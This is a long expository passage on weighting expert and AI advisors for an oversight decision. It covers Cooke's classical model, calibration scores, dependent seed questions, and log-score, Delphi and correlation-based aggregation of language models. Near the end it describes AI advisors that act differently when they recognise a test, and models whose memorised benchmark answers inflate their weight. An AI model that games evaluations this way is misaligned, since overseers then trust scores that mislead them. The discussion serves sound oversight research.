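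Some answers are so implausible that an overseer can discount them without further testing. If E had recommended a wall of 45 metres, the engineers would rightly suspect a misplaced decimal point. Ignoring what they already know about tides would make their decision worse and let any advisor mislead them by stating an absurd figure with enough confidence. The IPCC was similarly justified in discounting the hot models because it had evidence from past climates and physics as well as recent temperatures.

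On the other hand, the town asked for advice because it did not know how high the wall should be. If it accepts only the answers it expected, it cannot discover that its expectations were wrong. The engineers' prior belief may also come from the same textbook or tide record that A, B and C used, in which case it adds no separate evidence against E. And if the engineers check the working only when an answer surprises them, they will miss mistakes in the other advisors' work.

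An overseer can therefore fairly count an answer against the advisor that gave it to the extent that the overseer has reasons to doubt the answer that are independent of the other advisors and their sources, provided those reasons are counted only once. The engineers would easily have such reasons to doubt a recommendation of 45 metres. They lack them for E's 4.5 metres, unless they find something like a reliable flood record that contradicts E's method. They could check all five advisors in the same way, which would also show whether 2.1 metres is too low.

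Investigating an outlier can reveal a fault in the evidence. Katzenberger and colleagues describe how one set of El Niño forecasts differed from the others, and scientists traced the difference to previously unknown faults in the underlying data. If E's high figure led the engineers to inspect the tide gauge, they might find that it had been sinking for years.

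## Cooke's method: weighting experts by seed questions

The town can score its experts on questions with known answers, then decide how much to trust each one without relying on the answer in dispute. Roger Cooke's *classical model* (1991) turns these scores into weights. The experts answer with ranges, so the model can also measure whether they judge their own uncertainty accurately.

### From three values to a weight

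An expert answers seed questions and questions about the target quantities, which nobody can look up. For each question, the expert gives a 5% value (the true value has a 5% chance of being lower), a median and a 95% value. These three values divide the possible outcomes into four bins. Over many seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

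Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, describes the calculation. The analyst finds the share of true values in each bin, s, and measures how far these shares are from the expected shares, p, using the relative entropy

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s / p),

which is zero when they match. With N seed questions, the *calibration score* is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so a score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

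Calibration alone hardly penalises vague answers. An expert with ten ranges so wide that they all contain the true value, half of the time below the median and half above, still scores 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's answers, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this interval that each bin covers, the information score is

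Σ p ln(p / r),

averaged over the questions.

An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Cooke stresses that a weight of zero means only that a smaller group already captures what the expert contributed, not that the expert has been rejected.

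The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, not of their three values. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows the difference with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their values gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging their distributions gives a range that covers both opinions.

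### Two engineers and ten ports

Suppose two human engineers, Ana and Ben, estimate last winter's highest water level at each of ten ports before the ports publish their records.

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% value and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the median and the 95% value | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

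For Ana, the relative entropy is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = 0.044. Ana's 90% ranges are 3 metres wide and Ben's are 1 metre wide. To calculate the information scores, suppose that the comparison interval is 5 metres wide at every port, with each median in the middle.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.044 | 1.057 |
| 2N × relative entropy | 0.89 | 21.1 |
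| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Share of the weight | 99.94% | 0.06% |

Ben's information score is five times Ana's, but Ana's calibration score is about 8,400 times Ben's. Halving a range adds only about 0.6 to the information score, so Ben would have to halve every range about 3,000 more times to match Ana's weight, even if his calibration got no worse. Any cutoff above 0.0001 removes Ben. The combined forecast for a target question, such as the highest water level of the next fifty years, is effectively Ana's.

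Cooke calls calibration a "fast" function because it changes so sharply with the number of misses.

| True values outside the 90% range | Bin counts | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 10 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 of 10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |
| 7 of 10 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 |

The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer bin. A single question can change the weights considerably. If another engineer, Cem, had Ana's information score and the record in the table's second row, the difference of one port would give Ana 73% of the weight and Cem 27%.

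### How the weights perform on real panels

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 32 of the studies, but this was a weak test because it used the same questions to set the weights and to score them.

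The target questions would provide a stronger test, but analysts rarely learn the answers. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. The combined score with performance weights was typically 1.44 times the score with equal weights.

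Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, and the typical ratio rose to 1.63. The 49 include the earlier 33, so performance weights did better in all 16 added studies, unless the earlier results changed.

The advantage came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to a 90% range about half as wide. A town that fears building its wall too low might reasonably prefer the wider range that equal weights give.

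Using the experts' ranges improves single best estimates more than weighting the experts by performance does. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians typically had an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution's median. Changing from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by only about 11%. They also appear to have used the same questions to set the weights.

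For one of these questions, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

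About three-quarters of the 530 experts were poorly calibrated, with calibration scores below 0.05. The method depends heavily on the panel's best expert. In Colson and Cooke's test, the typical ratio was 1.54 when that expert's calibration score was above 0.05 and 1.14 when it was lower. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights.

### The ice-sheet study

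Ice sheets are hard to model, so climate scientists have used Cooke's method to estimate how much their melting will raise sea levels. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, built on a 2013 study. They brought together 22 experts in the United States and Britain in 2018, according to *Climate change* on the website Skeptical Science. Cooke and colleagues' dataset for the study covers 20 experts and 16 seed questions.

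*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the target questions, which was how many millimetres of sea-level rise Greenland would contribute by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C. The experts gave separate 5%, 50% and 95% values for snow accumulation, run-off and ice discharge.

Bamber and colleagues found that the 90% range of the combined forecast for high emissions included a total sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100. For 2200, with 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution alone was 7.5 metres.

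Leaving out three of the 16 seed questions could change whether an expert determined the whole forecast or had no influence on it. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight of the 20 experts had some weight in at least one set, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the weighting method, not any particular set of weights. The 2013 ice-sheet study, with 10 experts and 11 seed questions, was one of the seven studies in which equal weights did better in Colson and Cooke's test.

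### Clemen's objections

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly on each question. An extreme example shows that it may not. Suppose an expert knows only that twenty water levels all lie between 0 and 10 metres. The expert could answer as follows:

- on nine questions, a 5% value below 0 and a median above 10;
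- on nine more, a median below 0 and a 95% value above 10;
- on one question, all three values above 10;
- on the last question, all three values below 0.

The bins then contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values, a perfect match, so the calibration score is 1. Placing two of the three values close together on each question would also give a high information score, so the expert would score well on both measures without answering any question honestly.

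Cooke's defence is that the score is proper for averages, meaning that in the long run experts get the best expected score only if the probabilities they state match the average frequencies they believe in. The dishonest expert meets this condition, because the true value falls below the stated 5% value on one question in twenty. Colson and Cooke reply that scoring each question separately and adding up the results also has a fault. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. An automatic scoring program would miss the trick with the water levels, which someone reading the answers would easily spot.

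Clemen also asked whether performance weights still help on questions that the analyst did not use to set them, which Cooke (2008) called the most important issue Clemen had raised. To test this, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and scored the forecast for the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Using the same approach, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40.

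Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. They do equally well over all ten tosses, so they get equal weight and the combined chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of the missing tail falls to 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%.

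In this example, a weaker form of the bias remains when the analyst removes two tosses. The bias may therefore have counted against performance weights in Colson and Cooke's own test, though performance weights still won. In an earlier test, in 2008, Cooke instead divided the seed questions of 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons.

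### How many seed questions, and which

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts is worthwhile. According to Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, they argued that ten seed questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform.

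Both sides have a point, because the number of questions needed depends on how different the experts are. Across Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are enough to reveal a gap that large, but too few to separate experts of similar quality. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of true values still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two of ten, as Ana did.

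Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten seed questions. Colson and Cooke found no link between the number of questions and the method's advantage over equal weights, but none of their studies had more than 17. They did find that the weights became much more stable when set with more questions.

Williams and colleagues pass on the advice that seed questions about future events are better than those about past ones, and that questions from the experts' own field are better than questions from a neighbouring one, though harder to write. Cooke and colleagues recommend including a specialist in the subject on the team that writes the questions. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing the questions.

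Discussion is an alternative to weighting experts. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first give their own distributions, then compare them and agree on what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe. In 2019, Williams and colleagues compared this method with performance weights and equal weights on the same panel, while planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and group discussion did best. However, this was only one panel, and discussion can also lead to conformity.

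### Seed questions that share a surprise

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but the same storm may have hit all ten of Ana and Ben's ports. In the extreme case, all ten true values always fall in the same bin. A perfectly calibrated expert would then have a 5% chance that all ten fall above the expert's 95% values, and would get a calibration score below one in a trillion if they did. Even if all ten fell in one of the middle bins, the score would be only about 0.001.

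*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated weaker dependence between questions. About 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05 when the questions are independent. With the strongest dependence tested, 14% did so on ten questions and 68% on a hundred. Adding related questions makes the problem worse because the formula treats each one as new evidence.

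Calleo proposes a correction similar to Kish's formula for correlated advisors. The analyst estimates how strongly the questions are related, calculates how many independent questions they are worth, and uses that number instead of N. If Ana and Ben's ten questions were worth only five, the scores would change as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent questions | 0.83 | 0.0001 | about 8,400 |
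| Worth five independent questions | 0.93 | 0.014 | about 65 |

Ana still gets most of the weight, but the evidence against Ben is much weaker. Existing software already had a setting that reduces N in this way, but there was no statistical basis for choosing its value. Calleo also offers more elaborate corrections for small sets of questions and uneven dependence.

In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. The estimates depended on which questions were assumed to be related, and for the 21 questions on political violence they ranged from about 8 to 15. Calleo also recalculated 45 published studies, assuming that each study's questions were equivalent to half as many independent ones. More than 5% of the total weight shifted between experts in 44% of the studies,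 but a different expert received the most weight in only 9%.

In Calleo's simulations, the correction made the scores fairer but left the combined forecast about as accurate as before or slightly less accurate. On new questions, the standard method, which optimises the cutoff, had an error between about 6% lower and 1% higher than equal weights. Performance weights without a cutoff reduced the error by 13% to 19%. The optimised cutoff had improved the scores in Colson and Cooke's data, but they made that comparison on the same questions that had set the weights.

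Dependent questions also complicate the evidence for Cooke's method. Calleo points out that a random split can put related questions in both halves, so an expert who was right about one shared event does well in both. Calleo therefore recommends keeping related questions in the same half. The shuffling test may have the same weakness as a random split. If Ana's ranges were higher than Ben's and last winter was stormy, Ana could look consistently better at all ten ports because of a single correct guess.

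### Errors that experts share

The weights don't account for errors that experts share, because each calibration score depends only on that expert's own record. Suppose two of Ana's former students give the same answers as Ana, and a fourth engineer, Dora, has an equally good record but uses different methods. Each of the four gets 25% of the weight, so Ana's approach gets 75%. A cutoff can't correct this, because it would keep or remove Ana and both students together.

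Averaging distributions reduces the effect of correlated errors. The average of three identical distributions is the same distribution, so the students' agreement does not narrow the forecast, as it would if the analyst multiplied their likelihood ratios. The ice-sheet study accounted for correlation between physical processes in the ice, which raised its estimates by roughly 15%, but not for correlation between the experts' errors.

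Seed questions can reveal an error that the whole panel shares, because every expert's calibration score will be low. The weights don't show this, because they always add up to one. In the political violence study, all 15 experts that Calleo scored had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the standard method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. An overseer should therefore check the scores before using the weights. Low scores across the panel could come from a shared bias or from an unusual event that affected all the seed questions. Calleo suggests using past records of the same quantities to tell which.

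Cooke considered fitting all the weights together, as Grusdt and colleagues do for climate models. This would account for shared errors, but he rejected it because the resulting weights do not generally reflect each expert's performance, and because experts might slant their answers to get the result they want. An analyst could instead divide each of Cooke's weights by the "effective repetition" from the ClimWIP formula. Ana and the two students would then share half of the weight, and Dora would get the other half. However, this would give experts a new reason to be dishonest, since they could gain weight by moving their answers away from their colleagues'.

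## Cooke-style weighting of language models

An overseer can put far more seed questions to AI advisors than to people. The human panels in Colson and Cooke's comparison answered 7 to 17 each, while a language model can answer hundreds in an afternoon and give a probability for every option. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used such answers to weight panels of language models. They call their method Cooke-style, but its formula differs from Cooke's in ways that change the weights considerably.

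### From log scores to weights

For each subject, Zheng and Zhang took the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer on each seed question, and averaged the results. If sᵢ is this average log score for model i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σ exp(τsₘ),

where the sum runs over all the models, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best ones. Zheng and Zhang normally set τ to 1, which makes each weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers.

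Suppose two advisors each choose the right option on nine of ten seed questions.

| | Advisor X | Advisor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the right answer, nine questions | 90% | 70% |
| Probability given to the right answer, tenth question | 1% | 20% |
| Average log score | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Weight, τ = 1 | 48% | 52% |
| Weight, τ = 10 | 32% | 68% |

X loses weight because it gave almost no probability to the right answer to the tenth question. If weights were based on accuracy alone, the two advisors would have equal weight.

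The log score is calculated separately for each question, while Cooke's calibration score is calculated for a whole set of answers at once. Dishonest answers therefore can't balance out the way they did in the example of the twenty water levels. The log score also combines knowledge and calibration in one number, so there is no separate information score. It has no cutoff, so even the worst model keeps some weight.

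The resulting weights are much more equal than Cooke's, because Cooke's calibration score becomes more severe as the number of questions grows and an average log score does not. The overall log scores of Zheng and Zhang's seven models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, would give weights between 10% and 19%, compared with 14% each under equal weighting. Zheng and Zhang describe the weights as concentrated on the strongest models, which would require a higher τ or much larger gaps between models within subjects than the overall scores suggest. If τ equalled the number of seed questions, the weights would be as lopsided as Ana and Ben's. On the harder test MMLU-Pro, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average lead over Gemini 3 Flash would give Claude about 3,300 times Gemini's weight after 50 questions.

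### Strong panels and mixed panels

Zheng and Zhang used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and scored the combined answers on the rest, averaging over five random splits. They tested a panel of three strong models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) and a larger panel that added four weaker ones.

| Panel and test | Majority vote | Equal average | Log-score weights | Best single model |
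|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong, MMLU | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Three strong, MMLU-Pro | 87.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven mixed, MMLU | 92.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| Seven mixed, MMLU-Pro | 84.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Adding the four weaker models lowered the majority vote's score by two to three percentage points but barely changed the weighted result. The weights therefore helped mainly by limiting the weaker models' influence, and an overseer could have achieved much the same result by leaving those models out. On MMLU-Pro, Claude alone did as well as any combination, and an overseer would have identified it as the best model from the seed questions.

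Combining the models did reduce confident mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, Claude gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for the weighted panel of seven. But weighting the models equally also gave 1.8%, so the improvement came from averaging probabilities, not from the weights. The weighted panel's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 14 for Claude, probably because averaging had made the panel underconfident.

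### When most of the advisors are faulty

Zheng and Zhang then added artificial advisors that answered at random, gave confident wrong answers or always picked the same option. As more were added, voting lost accuracy quickly, while the log-score weights lost the least. A harder test combined the three strong models with five artificial advisors that were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics.

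| Rule | Accuracy on economics | Accuracy on all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Majority vote | 71.6% | 93.3% |
| One log-score weight per model | 84.7% | 94.6% |
| Accuracy weights by subject | 85.8% | 96.6% |
| Log-score weights by subject | 88.9% | 97.4% |

The formula explains how three advisors can outweigh five. An advisor that typically gives the right answer a 1% chance has a weight of 0.01 before the weights are scaled to add up to one, so five such advisors have a total weight of 0.05. The three real models' overall scores on MMLU-Pro would give them a total of about 1.33 before scaling. The figures for all subjects are less realistic because the artificial advisors knew answers outside economics that the real models did not.

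Separate weights for each subject also help when an advisor is good at only one subject. When the artificial advisors were specialists in biology, business or economics, these weights gave 100% accuracy on business, compared with 88.4% for a single weight per model.

However, subject weights need more seed questions. With five per subject, the mixed panel's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 85.9% with subject weights and 86.5% with a single weight per model. With fifty per subject, it was 87.4% with subject weights and 86.8% with single weights. An overseer with few seed questions should therefore pool them across subjects.

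### Estimating risks that nobody can measure

An overseer often needs a number that nobody can look up, rather than an answer to a multiple-choice question. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. A language model also wrote the summary.

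They did not weight the panellists, but they checked the method on questions with known answers. Each panel estimated how often an AI agent had succeeded at a set of hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. On three benchmarks, panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have remembered those results.

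The panellists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. They did not present these as 90% ranges, so Cooke's calibration score does not strictly apply, but a human expert whose 90% ranges contained the true value only 39% of the time would score close to zero.

The five specialists were also less varied than their job titles suggest. In a study of ransomware risk, answers from different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists read the summary, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. A panel of personas on one model is therefore closer to one advisor asked five times than to five advisors, and an overseer would learn more by adding a second base model.

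Lorenz and Fritz also compared the panels with human experts. In a study of how AI might help people develop malware, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8. When the models repeated the 2019 ice-sheet study, their median estimate of the sea-level rise from melting ice by 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz could not rule out that the models had been exposed to the published study, but that would presumably have brought their answers closer to the human ones.

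One disagreement came from the wording of the question. The ransomware panels had to estimate how AI would change the payment, given a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most panellists started from the product of these figures, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An advisor that misread a seed question with the same ambiguity would have received a lower weight, even if it knew the subject well.

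### How seed questions can mislead

**The advisor may already have seen the answers.** *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave each of four base models some solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their correct answers. It reproduced 85% of one science test and 96% of a set of programming problems. Its average score over 20 tests was 85.2, the highest of the four models. Counting every leaked question as wrong reduced its score to 68.6, the lowest. This correction is severe, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

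A modest leak of seed questions can give the worse of two advisors more weight. Suppose F assigns the right answer a probability of 50% on new questions and 99% on ones it has memorised, while G assigns it 60% on all questions. G is better on new questions, but the log score gives F more weight once F has memorised about 27% of the seed questions.

Douven found signs of this in forecasts of current events. The large commercial models' lead over small local ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when Douven used only questions settled after every model's training data ended. Most of the commercial models had later training data, so they could have read about more of the outcomes. Leaked seed questions may still be of some use. Douven learned the weights entirely from questions that some models might have seen, and they still beat the plain average on new questions.

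Leaks are hard to remove. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, partial solutions and online discussions can give away an answer even after a developer has deleted exact copies of the question. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a question is free of leaks, and that leaks do not always change the ranking of models.

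**The seed questions may be easier than the decision.** Gemini scored slightly higher than Claude on MMLU in Zheng and Zhang's tests, but Claude led by about 2.5 percentage points on the harder MMLU-Pro. An overseer who set the weights with MMLU would have given Gemini slightly more weight, even though Claude did better on the harder test. The gap in difficulty is much wider between the town's questions about ordinary tides and its decision about the next fifty years. Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels disagreed most on such distant projections.

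Asking more questions of the same kind does not solve this. Calleo shows that if every pair of seed questions in Cooke's format has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set is worth at most about 15 independent questions, however many it contains. The town could therefore learn less from a thousand questions about water levels in one harbour than from a few dozen varied ones.

**A model update can make the record out of date.** *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of two versions of the Chinese model Kimi on programming tasks with hidden marking rules. Kimi K3 never stated a rule that it had not been given. Its successor, K3.1, did so in 23% of its attempts, and it kept following the old rules after the auditors changed the tasks to contradict them. The update changed what a good score meant as well as how the model behaved. The town should therefore record which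 version it tested and repeat the test after every update, with new questions if the developer might train on the old ones.

**The advisor may behave differently when it recognises a test.** Zheng and Zhang's faulty advisors made the same kinds of mistake on the seed questions as on the others, which is why the weighting could detect them. Suppose instead that five advisors give the right answer a 90% chance on seed questions but answer the real question wrongly, while three honest advisors give the right answer a 50% chance on every question. The five would have 75% of the weight when the town asked about its wall. The town could hide its seed questions among routine requests, but an advisor could still tell that a question about the next fifty years is not a test, because nobody knows the answer yet.

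### Discounting shared errors with labelled answers

Like Cooke's weights, log-score weights ignore shared errors, so three copies of an advisor get three full weights. Several newer methods also use the correlation between advisors' errors. These methods may offer only limited improvement, since Kohli found that better ways of combining the nine judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Manrique and colleagues conclude from their test on Colombian law that improvement must come from better models or giving models reliable sources, but the only combination they report is a majority vote.

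An overseer can use the correlations to choose the panel's members. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one whose answers provide the most *mutual information*, the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about the truth. If an advisor is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, adding two copies of it provides no new information. Adding two advisors that are right only 70% of the time, but err independently, raises the accuracy of the best combined answer from 80% to 82.6%.

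The researchers tested 12 models on yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions. Most of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI. Their method instead chose two models from OpenAI and one each from three other developers, all fairly accurate. Its error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. On MMLU, with six models, the rates were 14.1% and 14.9%. A method that only avoided similar answers did worse than both on the medical questions because it chose some weak models.

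These small gains required about 6,700 labelled medical questions and 8,000 from MMLU. The method needs so many because it calculates how often "yes" was right for each pattern of answers. Five advisors can produce 32 patterns and twelve can produce 4,096, many of which rarely occur. With 100 labelled questions, an overseer of five advisors would have an average of about three per pattern.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate the lowest error rate that any panel can reach if every pair of models is equally correlated. If each model is right with probability a, the limit for an unlimited number of models is

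Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between hidden bell-curve variables that determine the errors. This correlation is usually higher than the phi coefficient for the same pair. Its average for the medical questions was 0.55. At that level, models that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong together on 13% of the questions, however many the overseer added. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit would be 3%.

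Hossain and colleagues use error correlations to decide which majority verdicts to keep. Their *CorrFilter* gives each verdict the score

number of supporters / √(sum of all the error correlations among the supporters),

where each supporter also counts as having a correlation of 1 with itself. If A, B and C have error correlations of 0.8 with each other, a verdict that only they support scores 3 / √7.8 = 1.07. One that only D and E support scores 2 / √2 = 1.41 if their errors are independent. The filter would therefore trust the second verdict more, although it cannot overturn a three-to-two vote.

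Their *Bias-Cluster* filter instead counts only supporters from outside a group of judges known to share a weakness, such as favouring whichever response comes first. To test both filters, they took 2,000 pairs of responses and reversed some reference answers where judges with this weakness had backed the losing response. Each method kept the same number of verdicts.

| Reference answers reversed | Keep if 75% of judges agree | CorrFilter | Bias-Cluster |
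|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.4% right | 81.7% right | 87.2% right |
| 20% | 79.1% right | 75.8% right | 81.4% right |

Bias-Cluster helped because it matched the fault Hossain and colleagues had created. When they reversed answers in a way that did not involve a particular group of judges, both filters did slightly worse than requiring 75% agreement. They left out the experiment on the kind of error CorrFilter was meant for because its two conditions were not comparable. They estimate that choosing a filter takes about 100 trusted labels. On eight sets of factual claims, neither filter beat a plain majority.

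The correlations could also be misleading. As Hossain and colleagues reversed more answers, the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority became less reliable.

### Weights without an answer key

Labelled answers are scarce for exactly the questions that matter most to an overseer, so some researchers estimate weights from the advisors' answers alone. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, first work out the best weights for advisors whose accuracy is known. If errors are independent and there are K options, an advisor that is right with probability x should have a weight of

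ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

On a yes-or-no question, one advisor that is right 90% of the time outweighs two that are each right 70% of the time, but not three.

They then estimate each accuracy from how often the advisors agree. For yes-or-no questions and independent errors, two advisors with accuracies x and y agree with a probability a such that

2a − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

With three advisors, there are three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies without anyone having to mark their answers. If X and Y agree 68% of the time, and each agrees with Z 62% of the time, then X and Y must be right 80% of the time and Z 70%, assuming all three do better than chance.

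With four strong models, the method answered 90.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 89.3% for a majority vote. The best single model answered 91.0% correctly, but an overseer without labels would not have known which model that was. On two other datasets, the method beat both the vote and the best model by about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

This calculation can fail when some models are copies of each other. Suppose X and Y are identical and right 80% of the time, while Z is right 70% of the time and errs independently. X and Y always agree, and each agrees with Z 62% of the time. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for X and Y and only 62% for Z, so the copies get all the weight. The town's advisors A, B and C would benefit in the same way. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to dependent errors. Their weights still beat a majority vote by over one percentage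 point on MMLU when the panel included two models from each of four families, though those models were much less alike than copies.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that a formula which assumes independence can assign a wrong answer a probability close to 1, even when it uses the correct accuracy for every judge. It proposes a model with a term for each pair of judges, so that agreement between two judges who usually agree counts for less. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also learned weights from unlabelled answers and reached 76.9% accuracy, about the same as weights fitted to labelled ones. Allowing for correlated errors made the result slightly less accurate. The combined answers had an average confidence of 99.1%, so an overseer who trusted that figure would have expected almost no mistakes.

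In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of judges' shared errors instead of measuring the correlation between each pair of judges. They assume that scores reflect both the quality of a response and shared distractions, such as its length. A statistical procedure separates hidden factors that affect many judges from links between individual judges. They treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and weight the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

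On six sets of ratings, CARE's error was on average 17% lower than a plain average's and 13% lower than a majority vote's. The largest reduction, 26.8%, was relative to a majority vote on a dataset where the plain average also beat the vote, and CARE's error there was 9% lower than the plain average's. CARE has two versions, and which one did better varied between datasets. On one set of preferences, one version was right 54% of the time and the other 70%, compared with 63% for a plain average. An overseer without labels could not have checked which version was more accurate.

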